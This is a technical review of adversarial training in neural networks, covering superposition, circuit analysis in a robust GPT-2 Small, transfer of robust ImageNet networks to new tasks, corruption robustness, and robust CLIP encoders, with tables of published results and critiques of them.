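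The dual norms from the linear case explain the difference. Suppose the core feature and the background feature both equal y during training. The weights (1, 0) use only the core feature, and the weights (0.5, 0.5) give the same predictions using both. For an l2 adversary, the penalty is ε times the l2 norm of the weights, which is 1 for the first pair and 0.71 for the second, so using the background lowers the penalty. For an l∞ adversary, the penalty uses the l1 norm, which is 1 for both pairs. If the background feature equals 2y instead, the weights (0, 0.5) give the same predictions with an l1 norm of 0.5, so the l∞ penalty also favours using the background.

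In practice the background is a less reliable guide than the object, so using it raises the error on ordinary images. But it also reduces the penalty, by an amount that grows with ε, so a larger radius can make a less reliable cue worth using. This benefit disappears when the cue fails, as with a cow on a beach.

Moayeri and colleagues then tested twenty adversarially trained networks on five image datasets and found that they relied on backgrounds more than standard networks did. Someone who adopts an adversarially robust network because its gradients look sensible may therefore get one that does worse when objects appear in unfamiliar places.

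### Why overlapping features are easy to attack

Much of the recent work explains adversarial vulnerability by how networks store features. A layer with n units has n dimensions, but a network may benefit from representing many more than n features. It can fit them in by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular, which researchers call superposition. Each feature then causes small false readings in others. This does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

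Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied the effect in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Their model compresses m features x into n dimensions and tries to recover them:

$$h = Wx,\qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Suppose the model stores five features in two dimensions as unit vectors spaced 72° apart. If the first feature has a value of 1 and the others are zero, the readings before the bias and ReLU are 1 for the first feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero and a small negative bias removes the 0.31s, so the model recovers the input despite the overlap between features.

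An adversary can activate all five features slightly, in proportion to 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, so that the other four all push the first feature's reading in the same direction. That reading then changes by 1.58 times the length of the perturbation. Without overlap, it could change by at most that length. For m features spread evenly over n dimensions, the factor is √(m/n), so it is 2.24 for 100 features in 20 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues found that the vulnerability of their toy models more than tripled as superposition formed, and that it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

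Gorton and Lewis expanded this into a general explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025). In toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They found signs of a similar reduction in a ResNet-18. *Adversarial vulnerability from interference between features in superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) showed in artificial tasks that superposition is enough to create adversarial examples. The arrangement of features predicted which perturbations would work, and the team found related patterns in a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. They suggest that attacks transfer between networks because similar training produces similar arrangements.

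The interference account is compatible with the account of non-robust features, which describes which patterns in the data a network uses. Interference occurs when the network has to pack those patterns together. Unlike the non-robust features account, it does not require a perturbation to carry useful information about the class it imitates, which may be how some of Nakkiran's "bugs" arise.

### Whether adversarial training reduces superposition

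A network could reduce interference by rearranging its features or by representing fewer of them. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) found that adversarially trained toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions had less superposition and dropped more features than standard ones. Adversarial training used an equal mixture of clean inputs and inputs altered by a one-step l2 attack with a radius of 10% of the average input length. Elimadi measured superposition as the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of dimensions, which is 2.5 for the five arrows above. A feature counted as dropped if its weights had a length below 0.01.

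To see which features adversarial and standard training drop, Elimadi multiplied 30 of the features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2, which made the 70 weak and easily overwritten. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 at each of four sparsity levels, while standard training dropped none at the two highest levels.

The clean result depends heavily on the set-up. At a sparsity of 0.9, the attack radius is about 0.95, while an active weak feature has a value of just under 0.2, so the radius is several times what the adversary needs to erase any weak feature. Elimadi also restricted the sparsity to a range in which adversarially trained models consistently drop more features. The task is to reconstruct the input, so "non-robust" here means faint and is unrelated to predicting a label. The experiment shows one way superposition can fall, but not how common this is in image classifiers.

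Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, studied real classifiers, where nobody knows the true features. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few of them. If pᵢ is dictionary entry i's share of the total activity, the effective number of features is

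$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big)$$

and superposition is F divided by the number of neurons. Four entries with equal shares give F = 4. If one of them has 70% of the activity and the others have 10% each, F is only 2.6. On toy models with known answers, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true values.

Bereska and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, and CIFAR-10, using PGD at strengths up to ε = 0.3. They found no uniform reduction:

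- With two classes, adversarial training increased the effective number of features, up to twofold.
- With three classes, the number rose at ε = 0.1 and fell below its starting value at 0.3.
- With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%, though very wide single-layer networks gained features even then.

They explain this by how difficult the task is relative to the network's capacity. A network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, while one without it must drop some. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their effective features, and the late layers gained up to four times as many. When the researchers cut the network's width to a quarter, the gain in the late layers vanished. The explanation doesn't account for every result, since networks trained on two classes sometimes had fewer features than those trained on three. The main statistical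 tests also fit a straight line to each set of results, which cannot capture a rise followed by a fall.

The toy models do not contradict these findings. They have to fit 100 features into 20 dimensions, and Bereska and colleagues also see reductions when capacity is short. The ResNet-18 results are harder to reconcile. Gorton and Lewis inferred that a robust network had less superposition because a sparse autoencoder could reconstruct its activations more accurately. According to Huang and colleagues, Gorton and Lewis saw a stronger effect at larger training radii. But activations can be easy to reconstruct from many features or from few. The entropy measure is also ambiguous, because it rises when a network uses the same features more evenly, as in the example above, where F goes from 2.6 to 4 with no new features.

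Neither method counts features directly, so the two can give different results without either being wrong. Bereska and colleagues recommend using their numbers only to compare networks measured in the same way. Their results still rule out the simplest version of the hypothesis, that a network must store fewer features to become robust.

### Circuits in a robust language model

If robust networks were simpler inside, it would be easier to work out how they compute their answers. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, tested whether they are simpler using GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Elimadi gave one copy further ordinary training on a billion tokens and trained another adversarially on the same text, applying ten-step PGD to the token embeddings inside an l2 ball with a radius of 10% of the average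 embedding length. Attacks of this kind raised the loss of the standard copy by 1.64 and that of the robust copy by 0.36.

The main task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Both copies were over 99% accurate. The robust copy had simpler representations by two measures. A sparse autoencoder reconstructed its activations with 2.65% less error, and 1,196 of the autoencoder's features were active at the relevant words, compared with 1,612 for the standard copy.

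Elimadi then looked for the circuit behind the behaviour, a small set of the model's 32,491 internal connections that can produce it alone. The test keeps the chosen connections at their normal values and gives all the others the values they would have if the two names were swapped. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the right name that remains. The table shows the smallest tested number of connections that reached each level of faithfulness.

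| Faithfulness | Standard copy | Robust copy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

A circuit that roughly accounts for the behaviour is no smaller in the robust copy than in the standard one, and at 70% it is larger, but a circuit that accounts for nearly all of the behaviour is much smaller in the robust copy. Reaching 95% in the standard copy takes about half of all the connections, which is hardly a circuit. The tested sizes are far apart, so two circuits recorded as the same size could differ almost twofold, but the gaps at 90% and 95% are too wide for the spacing to explain. These gaps also appeared at other attack strengths and with a different collection of training text.

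So a cleaner representation does not guarantee a smaller circuit, and whether the circuit is smaller depends on how complete an explanation one wants. The evidence comes from one small model and one task on which both copies did equally well. On a second task, choosing a year later than a given one, the robust copy performed clearly worse (0.442 against 0.671 on a scale from −1 to 1), so a smaller circuit there could just reflect a weaker ability.

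### Diversity and stability

A network can also be simpler because it has lost useful features. Huang and colleagues measured the alignment and uniformity of CIFAR-10 representations. Alignment is how close an image's representation stays to that of its attacked version, and uniformity is how evenly the representations of different images spread out. Adversarial training improved alignment but reduced uniformity, which they interpret as a loss of feature diversity.

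Some of that loss appears avoidable. Huang and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network needed only 14 principal components (the directions in which its representations vary most) to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. When they added a diffusion model as a teacher, it needed 42. In a similar network, the teacher raised clean accuracy from 84.62% to 89.18% and robust accuracy from 55.27% to 57.71%. Adversarial training alone had therefore left out useful features that were compatible with robustness. The teacher also made ImageNet representations easier for a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct, so representations can become more diverse without becoming more entangled.

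*Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar, 2025) measures how attacks change a network's representations. It uses networks trained to distinguish pairs of MNIST digits, in which each input switches a set of gates on or off and so selects a subnetwork. In the standard network for 3s and 8s, the subnetworks of attacked digits overlapped with those of the opposite class about five times as much as before the attack, while in the adversarially trained network the overlap hardly changed. For all six pairs of digits, the overlap under attack was smaller in the adversarially trained network.

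In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) report that robust accuracy and the stability of representations can rank defences in opposite orders. They trained 45 small MNIST networks against three one-step attacks at five strengths. The attacks were FGSM, a step along the gradient with l2 length ε, and a step they call l∞-bounded, which rescales the gradient so that only its largest entry reaches ε. They measured how far each attack moved the networks' representations, relative to the usual distance between two images.

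When each network was tested on the attack it had trained on, the l∞-bounded group lost the least accuracy. But at the three higher strengths, its representations moved the furthest and the FGSM group's moved the least. The figures below are for the second-highest strength, where ε is 16/255 for the FGSM and l∞-bounded attacks and 1 for the l2 attack.

| Trained against | Accuracy lost under its own attack | Accuracy under FGSM |
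|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 18.6 points | 72.1% |
| l2 | 22.0 points | 68.4% |
| l∞-bounded | 8.9 points | 53.1% |

The reversal comes mostly from comparing attacks of unequal size. At this strength, FGSM moved images an average l2 distance of 1.33 and the l∞-bounded attack only 0.32, so the group with the best score was tested against the weakest attack. When all the networks face FGSM, accuracy gives the same ranking as the representations. Ismalej and colleagues acknowledge the unequal difficulty and see it as a reason to report both measures.

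Representation stability and accuracy can still improve by different amounts under the same attack, because a representation can move much less and still cross the decision boundary. At the highest strength, FGSM moved the standard network's representations by 0.414 on the relative scale and cut its accuracy to 3.8%. Training on the l∞-bounded attack reduced the movement to 0.300 but raised accuracy only to 19.2%, while FGSM training reduced it to 0.206 and raised accuracy to 53.3%. The l∞-bounded training thus gave more than half of FGSM training's improvement in stability but less than a third of its improvement in accuracy.

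## Do robust representations transfer better to new tasks?

Transfer learning reuses a network trained on one task, usually ImageNet classification, for another task with fewer labelled images. In fixed-feature transfer, researchers freeze the network and train only a new linear classifier on its representation. In full-network transfer, they start from the trained weights and update all of them.

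It was not obvious in advance that robust networks would transfer well. Kornblith, Shlens and Le found in 2019 that standard networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to transfer better, and adversarial training lowers ImageNet accuracy. But a robust representation keeps much of an image's recognisable content, which might help with classes the network has never seen.

### Twelve datasets at ten radii

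Salman and colleagues tested this with the l2-trained ImageNet networks whose clean accuracies appear above. They transferred four architectures, at ten values of ε including zero, to twelve image datasets. Some require fine distinctions, as in Birdsnap (500 bird species), Pets (37 breeds of cat and dog), Aircraft and Cars. Others contain broader categories, such as the objects in Caltech-101 and Caltech-256, the textures in DTD and the scenes in SUN397. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of a linear classifier on the frozen ResNet-50.

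| Dataset | ε = 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.61 | 85.35 | 91.10 | 92.86 | 94.77 | 94.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.94 | 65.61 | 74.18 | 77.14 | 79.43 | 78.20 |
| Aircraft | 37.27 | 38.79 | 41.64 | 41.83 | 39.32 | 37.65 |
| Cars | 44.52 | 46.15 | 47.28 | 45.58 | 40.34 | 36.32 |
| Caltech-101 | 88.95 | 90.54 | 91.04 | 91.07 | 87.43 | 84.35 |
| Caltech-256 | 82.21 | 82.10 | 81.21 | 79.72 | 75.42 | 71.07 |
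| Birdsnap | 48.35 | 49.19 | 47.48 | 45.38 | 37.10 | 30.95 |
| DTD | 68.14 | 68.21 | 65.21 | 63.97 | 59.59 | 57.68 |
| Flowers | 91.28 | 91.26 | 90.52 | 89.70 | 86.49 | 83.85 |
| Food | 65.49 | 65.02 | 64.23 | 62.86 | 58.90 | 55.77 |
| Pets | 90.92 | 91.05 | 89.57 | 87.84 | 82.54 | 76.69 |
| SUN397 | 54.69 | 53.45 | 53.43 | 51.88 | 49.30 | 46.84 |

The network trained at ε = 3 is more accurate than the standard network by 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 21 on CIFAR-100, but less accurate by 8 points on Pets and 11 on Birdsnap. It does worse than the standard network on nine of the twelve datasets. Accuracy on Aircraft, Cars and Caltech-101 is highest at radii of 0.5 or 1, with gains of two to five points. On the other seven datasets, which include Pets and Birdsnap, no radius raises accuracy by more than about two points, and most of the gains are under one point.

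Whether a robust network transfers better than a standard one depends on the radius and the task. For most tasks, some radius gives a network that transfers at least as well as the standard one, but the right radius varies by more than a factor of ten between tasks, and a poor choice can hurt transfer more than a good one helps it.

Training against l∞ balls instead of l2 balls gave similar gains in transfer accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the only datasets for which Salman and colleagues report l∞ results. With a frozen ResNet-50, accuracy rose from 78.16% to 93.68% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, and from 55.57% to 77.17% on CIFAR-100 at 4/255.

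### Updating the whole network

Most of the differences shrink when training can change all the weights. These are the full-network results for the same ResNet-50s:

| Dataset | ε = 0 | 0.5 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.20 | 97.86 | 98.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.02 | 86.64 | 86.43 |
| Aircraft | 85.62 | 84.77 | 83.77 |
| Cars | 90.97 | 90.59 | 89.28 |
| Caltech-101 | 93.42 | 93.79 | 89.97 |
| Caltech-256 | 84.19 | 84.02 | 77.81 |
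| Birdsnap | 73.38 | 73.21 | 71.05 |
| DTD | 75.09 | 73.19 | 70.02 |
| Flowers | 96.65 | 95.99 | 94.20 |
| Food | 87.57 | 87.44 | 86.82 |
| Pets | 93.49 | 92.50 | 88.13 |
| SUN397 | 62.24 | 61.28 | 58.40 |

With full training instead of frozen features, the gain on CIFAR-10 shrinks from 15 points to less than one. Accuracy rises from 97.20% to 98.15% at ε = 3, which is still a third fewer errors. The losses shrink too. On Birdsnap, the network trained at ε = 5 trails the standard one by 17 points with frozen features and by 2 after full training. Unlike training on frozen features, full training can rebuild the features that adversarial training removed.

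Salman and colleagues also used robust ResNet-50s as starting points for object detection, where a system draws boxes around objects, and instance segmentation, where it outlines them. The best robust starting point beat their standard one on every task. However, their standard network was not the strongest available, because the detection software's default settings suit a slightly different, older ResNet-50. That older standard network scored 0.07 points higher than the best robust one on COCO object detection.

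### Fine detail and image size

CIFAR images have only 32×32 pixels, so they must be enlarged about sevenfold for an ImageNet network. Salman and colleagues suspected that this explains why large radii work better on the two CIFAR datasets. Their granularity hypothesis is that the best ε depends on the size of the details that distinguish the classes. A network trained to ignore changes of size ε loses any detail smaller than that, as in their example of two classes that differ in one pixel. Telling two breeds of terrier apart may depend on such details, but telling a ship from a frog does not.

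To test this, they shrank the images of all twelve datasets to 32×32, enlarged them again, and repeated the transfer. With a frozen ResNet-50, the results were:

| Dataset, shrunk to 32×32 | ε = 0 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 56.55 | 78.86 |
| Caltech-256 | 42.73 | 59.79 |
| Pets | 53.98 | 69.43 |
| Aircraft | 15.87 | 28.59 |
| Flowers | 66.65 | 78.31 |
| Cars | 13.16 | 24.19 |
| SUN397 | 23.62 | 33.90 |
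| Food | 36.46 | 46.45 |
| Birdsnap | 13.85 | 22.98 |
| DTD | 41.28 | 43.83 |

The network trained at ε = 3 now does best on every dataset. On Pets, it has gone from 8 points behind to 15 points ahead. Image resolution clearly matters a great deal, but the reason is less clear. Salman and colleagues describe granularity partly in terms of the distance between classes, and argue that enlarging a small image spreads each difference over more pixels. That holds for CIFAR, whose images start small, but it can't explain the Pets result, because shrinking an image by averaging blocks of pixels and then copying each average back over its block never moves two images further apart. If distance determined the best radius, that radius should get smaller or stay the same when the images are shrunk.

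A simpler explanation is that shrinking the images removes fine detail for every network. The robust network loses little because it wasn't using that detail. The standard network loses patterns it relied on and also has to work with blurred images unlike its training images. In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) report a result consistent with this. They removed about the highest 14% of spatial frequencies from Caltech-101 images and retrained the last few layers of two ResNet-50s. The network trained at ε = 3 reached 85.3% and the standard one 80.7%. Shrinking the images to 32×32 gave almost the same gap, 83.7% against 79.1%.

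The large gains on CIFAR therefore show that robust features work much better on blurry, enlarged images. They are weak evidence that robust features are better in general, since the same features do worse on most of the full-resolution datasets. Here too, the effect is smaller with full-network transfer. On the shrunken Caltech-101, ε = 3 raises accuracy from 82.18% to 85.88%, and on the shrunken Pets it slightly lowers accuracy.

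### An odd baseline

The summary table in Salman and colleagues' paper makes robust networks look better than the ResNet-50 results do. For each dataset, it compares the best robust network across all architectures and radii with the best standard network across all architectures. With frozen features, robust networks score higher on all twelve datasets, by more than a point on nine of them. The detailed results in the appendix suggest that part of this advantage comes from one standard network that transfers unusually badly.

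The network in question is the ResNet-50 that is four times as wide as usual. Its frozen features give 79.81% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0 and 89.90% at ε = 0.01. On CIFAR-100 the jump is from 57.68% to 72.88%, and accuracy rises on eleven of the twelve datasets. But an l2 radius of 0.01, spread evenly over a 224×224 image, changes each value by less than a hundredth of one brightness step. ImageNet accuracy hardly moves either. The other architectures show nothing similar:

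| Architecture | Average change over 12 datasets, ε = 0 to 0.01 |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | −0.3 points |
| ResNet-50 | +0.8 points |
| ResNet-50, twice as wide | −1.0 points |
| ResNet-50, four times as wide | +4.7 points |

A tiny radius could have a large effect on a network with very steep gradients, but then the network half as wide should show some of that effect too. It seems more likely that the widest standard network differs from its robust counterparts in something besides ε, such as a detail of its training, or that this one run happened to produce a network that transfers poorly.

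This matters because the widest network supplies the best robust result on all twelve datasets. Leaving it out on both sides gives a different picture:

| Dataset | Lead of best robust network, as published | Lead without the widest network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 21.1 | 20.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.2 | 13.9 |
| Cars | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| Aircraft | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| Food | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| SUN397 | 2.8 | −0.8 |
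| Caltech-101 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Birdsnap | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Caltech-256 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| Flowers | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Pets | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| DTD | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The CIFAR gains are real, since they hardly change and also appear in the ResNet-18, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises from 75.91% to 91.59% as ε grows to 3. On the other datasets, the robust networks keep a lead of more than a point only on Aircraft, Cars and Caltech-101. Even the second column overstates their advantage, because it compares the best of 27 robust networks with the best of only three standard ones.

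Salman and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the radius using one set of random seeds and measuring accuracy with another. That removes the effect of luck in training the new classifier, but not in training the ImageNet network, if every trial for a given setting starts from the same one. Differences between neighbouring radii show how large that effect can be. On DTD, the ResNet-50 scores 68.14%, 70.21% and 67.52% at radii of 0, 0.01 and 0.03. On Cars, the widest network scores 49.46%, 38.77% and 48.73% at radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Training several ImageNet networks per radius would settle which of the small gains are real.

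### Accuracy and width

If robustness helps transfer and lower ImageNet accuracy hurts it, then the more accurate of two equally robust networks should transfer better. Salman and colleagues tested this with six other architectures at ε = 3. ImageNet accuracy ranged from 41.03% to 66.12%, and CIFAR-10 accuracy after full-network transfer rose with it, from 95.99% to 98.67%. A linear fit on ImageNet accuracy explained 97% of the variation in CIFAR-10 accuracy among the robust networks and 79% among their standard versions.

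The relation between ImageNet accuracy and transfer accuracy was also stronger for robust networks than for standard ones on CIFAR-100 and, barely, on Caltech-256, but it was weaker on Caltech-101, Cars, Flowers and Pets. With six networks, one bad run can distort the fit. On Flowers, the robust network with the lowest ImageNet accuracy scored 26.98%, while all the others exceeded 91%. More accurate robust networks still generally transferred better, so methods that raise clean accuracy at a fixed radius should also improve transfer.

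The same results can also be used to check whether ε = 3 is a good general choice. On both CIFAR datasets, the robust version of all six architectures did better than the standard version. On the other five datasets, the standard version did better in 29 of the 30 comparisons.

Salman and colleagues also report that robust networks benefit from width and standard ones do not. With frozen features at ε = 3, accuracy on Pets rises from 82.54% to 84.51% to 86.75% as the ResNet-50 becomes two and then four times as wide. Standard networks' accuracy on Birdsnap falls from 48.35% to 47.54% to 45.45%. The claim about robust networks is well supported, and the explanation is that wider networks lose less ImageNet accuracy at large radii. The decline in the standard networks depends heavily on the odd baseline. At ε = 0.01, the three Birdsnap figures are 48.86%, 47.47% and 50.72%, so the widest network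 is the best. An earlier study by Azizpour and others did find that width hurt the transfer of standard networks, so the effect may be real, but these experiments add little evidence for it.

### When labelled images are scarce

Utrera and colleagues asked how the robust network's advantage depends on the amount of training data for the new task. They took two pretrained ImageNet ResNet-50s, one standard and one adversarially trained at an l2 radius of 3, and retrained the last nine convolutional layers and the classifier without attacks. They repeated this on random subsets of the training data of different sizes, training 14,400 models in all. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters. Each pair of figures gives the standard network's accuracy first and the robust network's second.

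| Dataset | 100 images | 1,600 images | All images | No transfer, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.5 / 51.9 | 79.7 / 83.8 | 95.4 / 95.9 | 94.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.0 / 8.5 | 37.9 / 45.6 | 78.5 / 79.2 | 79.4 |
| SVHN | 23.5 / 37.9 | 62.1 / 77.8 | 95.3 / 96.0 | 96.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 66.1 / 71.8 | 85.4 / 87.6 | 94.5 / 94.7 | 94.0 |
| KMNIST | 34.3 / 51.8 | 74.1 / 85.0 | 98.1 / 98.4 | 99.0 |
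| MNIST | 68.7 / 83.8 | 94.5 / 97.1 | 99.2 / 99.4 | 99.7 |

The robust network can be much more accurate than the standard one when the new task has few training images. On SVHN, it does as well with 400 images (62.0% accuracy) as the standard network does with 1,600. With all the training images, its lead is less than one percentage point on every dataset, and a network trained from scratch beats both on four of the six.

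The gains are largest on digits and characters, which look least like ImageNet photographs. This fits the idea that robust features are less tied to the statistics of the source dataset. But the images in all six datasets are at most 32×32 pixels and were enlarged to ImageNet size, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of robustness when data are scarce from its benefit on blurry images. A test on a few hundred full-resolution photographs of birds or cars would help separate the two.

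Utrera and colleagues also looked at which training images the new classifiers relied on. An influence function estimates how much the loss on a test image would change if one training image counted for slightly more. When the networks were trained on 3,200 CIFAR-10 images, the most influential training image had the same label as the test image 78.6% of the time for the robust network and 55.1% for the standard one. The robust network was only about four percentage points more accurate, so its representation seems to place images of the same class closer together than one would expect from its accuracy alone.

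To test whether the attack is necessary, they also trained ImageNet networks with a single attack step and with Gaussian noise, limiting the perturbation's l2 length to 3 in both cases. One step improved transfer nearly as much as twenty. Noise helped less, but it still improved transfer on all six datasets and left ImageNet accuracy at 74.02%, against 57.90% for the twenty-step network. So any training that makes a network less sensitive to faint patterns provides part of the benefit, with a smaller loss of ImageNet accuracy.

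A preference for shape over texture doesn't fully explain the benefit either. Networks trained on Stylized ImageNet, in which every photograph has the texture of a painting, also learn to rely less on texture, but adversarially trained networks transferred better than these on every dataset Salman and colleagues tested.

### A theoretical account

*Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proves that adversarial training can improve a shared representation in a simplified setting. In this setting, several source tasks depend on the same few directions in the input. A learner estimates those directions from the source data, then fits a small classifier for the target task.

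A linear example shows how the radius could help. Suppose that each source task has two classes with means μ and −μ, and that the learner has a noisy estimate m of μ. It looks for a weight vector w, no longer than 1, that makes the average of y(w·x) as large as possible. Standard training sets w to m/‖m‖₂, which has length 1 whether the task's signal is strong or weak. An l2 adversary changes the quantity to be maximised to

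$$w\cdot m - \varepsilon\|w\|_2$$

For a w of length r in the direction of m, this equals r(‖m‖₂ − ε). The best length is still 1 if ‖m‖₂ is larger than ε, and zero if it is smaller, in which case the task contributes nothing. Suppose ε = 1 and two tasks have estimates of length 3 and 0.5, each containing noise of length about 0.4. The first direction is fairly accurate and the second is mostly noise. Standard training gives the two equal weight in the shared representation, while adversarial training keeps only the first. An l∞ adversary instead shrinks every coordinate of m towards zero by ε and removes those smaller than ε in magnitude, which helps when the useful directions involve few coordinates.

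The example also shows how a radius can be too large. At ε = 4, both tasks disappear, so neither direction is available to a target task that needs it. This matches the rise and fall in the fixed-feature results. However, the theory leaves out image resolution, which has the largest effect in the experiments. Training a deep network on 1,000 classes at once is also very different from solving a set of separate linear tasks.

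### Whether robustness carries over

Whether the new classifier is robust is a separate question from how accurate it is on ordinary images. Freezing the network protects the robustness of its representation, but the new linear layer can still place its boundaries too close to the images. Retraining the whole network on unattacked images uses an objective that doesn't penalize sensitivity to perturbations. Shafahi and colleagues found in 2020 that robustness to attacks falls as more layers are retrained.

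Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, studied robustness to image corruptions instead of attacks. They took four of Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50s, with radii of 0.1, 1, 3 and 5, and retrained them fully for object detection on COCO and for semantic segmentation, which assigns a category to every pixel. They then tested the results on images with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and heavy compression. Their measure is the relative drop in score:

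$$1 - \frac{\text{average score on corrupted images}}{\text{score on clean images}}$$

On ImageNet, the network trained at ε = 0.1 was the best of the four on both clean and corrupted images. After retraining for the new tasks, it still had the highest clean scores but also the largest relative drop on corrupted images. Yamada and Otani conclude that adversarial training doesn't help robustness transfer.

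The smaller relative drops at larger radii don't quite show that adversarial training helps, because relative drops are a poor guide when clean scores differ. A detector that falls from 40 to 24 loses 40% of its score, and one that falls from 34 to 22 loses only 35%, but the first is still better on corrupted images. The experiment does show that a network's rank on corrupted ImageNet images can reverse on a new task, so it is unsafe to choose a network for its ImageNet robustness and assume that the advantage will carry over.

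The same was true of other ways of making networks robust. Two ResNet-50s trained on heavily altered images kept much of their resistance to corruption when frozen. After full retraining, a Swin Transformer with no robustness training was more robust than either on detection and segmentation. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet-50 was the most robust of the group.

### Corrupted images and small radii

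Radii that defend against attacks are usually too large to help with corruption. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, trained ResNet-18s from scratch at many radii and tested them on corrupted versions of the same dataset, so no transfer to a new task was involved. On CIFAR-10, the best l2 radius was 0.1, a fifth of the usual one:

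| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1% | 74.6% |
| l∞ radius 1/255 | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| l2 radius 0.1 | 93.6% | 83.4% |
| Gaussian noise on every image | 92.5% | 80.5% |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 93.2% | 85.0% |
| AugMix | 95.0% | 86.9% |

At the usual l∞ radius of 8/255, accuracy on corrupted images was 73.8%, slightly lower than the standard network's. Kireev and colleagues argue that this explains why earlier researchers, who had mostly tested published models with large radii, disagreed about whether adversarial training helps.

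The corruptions move images at least ten times as far as the training radius of 0.1, so the benefit extends well outside the ball. But accuracy still fell on foggy and low-contrast images, as Yin and colleagues had found.

Training with noise on every image did worse than adversarial training, partly because the network adapted to one noise level. Its loss was lowest near that level and higher for both stronger and weaker noise. Mixing in clean images largely fixed this, and training on half clean and half noisy images beat l2 adversarial training. This method had an advantage, though, because the test corruptions include noise. AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of an image, did better still.

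The gain was small on full-sized photographs. With 100 ImageNet classes, the best l2 radius, 0.05, raised accuracy on corrupted images only from 47.5% to 48.4%. Per pixel, that radius is about fourteen times smaller than the best one on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training helped more when combined with other methods. A version that perturbs the network's hidden layers as well as the image raised AugMix's accuracy on corrupted images from 52.3% to 54.8%.

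### Encoders trained on captions

People now commonly build image systems on an encoder such as CLIP, and few still use a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet. OpenAI released CLIP in 2021 after training it on 400 million images with their captions. CLIP learns to give an image and its caption similar representations, so it can do zero-shot classification, which means classifying an image by comparing it with the names of the classes, without any training on the new task.

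Better encoders have since surpassed robust networks when a linear classifier is trained on frozen features, the setting where robust networks had looked most attractive. The largest CLIP model scored about 98% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100, compared with 95.5% and 81.2% for Salman and colleagues' best robust network. CLIP is bigger and was trained on several hundred times as many images, so this isn't evidence against adversarial training itself. But someone who only wants accurate features has better options than a robust ImageNet network.

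Researchers have since made CLIP itself robust. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, continued its training on ImageNet images, without labels, so that the representation of an attacked image stays close to the original encoder's representation of the clean one:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2\Big]$$

Here φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the new one. Because both give similar representations on clean images, the new encoder can replace the original inside a larger vision-language model without retraining the rest. The method protected such models against attacks on their input images and kept more clean accuracy than earlier robust versions of CLIP. But the new encoder's zero-shot accuracy on clean images was below the original's, and fell further when the radius grew from 2/255 to 4/255. In zero-shot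 classification, then, robustness reduces accuracy on new tasks, whereas the 2020 experiments often found that it increased accuracy.

The loss in transfer performance may depend on when the adversarial training happens. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) trained a CLIP-style model against attacks from the start, on web-scale data, instead of adapting a finished one. It reported robust accuracy on ImageNet about 20 points higher than the best earlier robust models, and better zero-shot recognition. That narrows the gap with ordinary encoders, but measuring the effect on transfer requires a comparison with a standard model trained on the same data for equally long.

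Robust encoders do seem to keep their advantage in one task, predicting which of two images people would judge more similar to a third. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that robust CLIP encoders matched human judgements better than the original encoders, even on unattacked images and without training on the task. Ignoring changes that people can't see should help directly here. Naming a bird species from its markings is closer to the opposite case, and the ImageNet results give little reason to expect a robust encoder to do better there.

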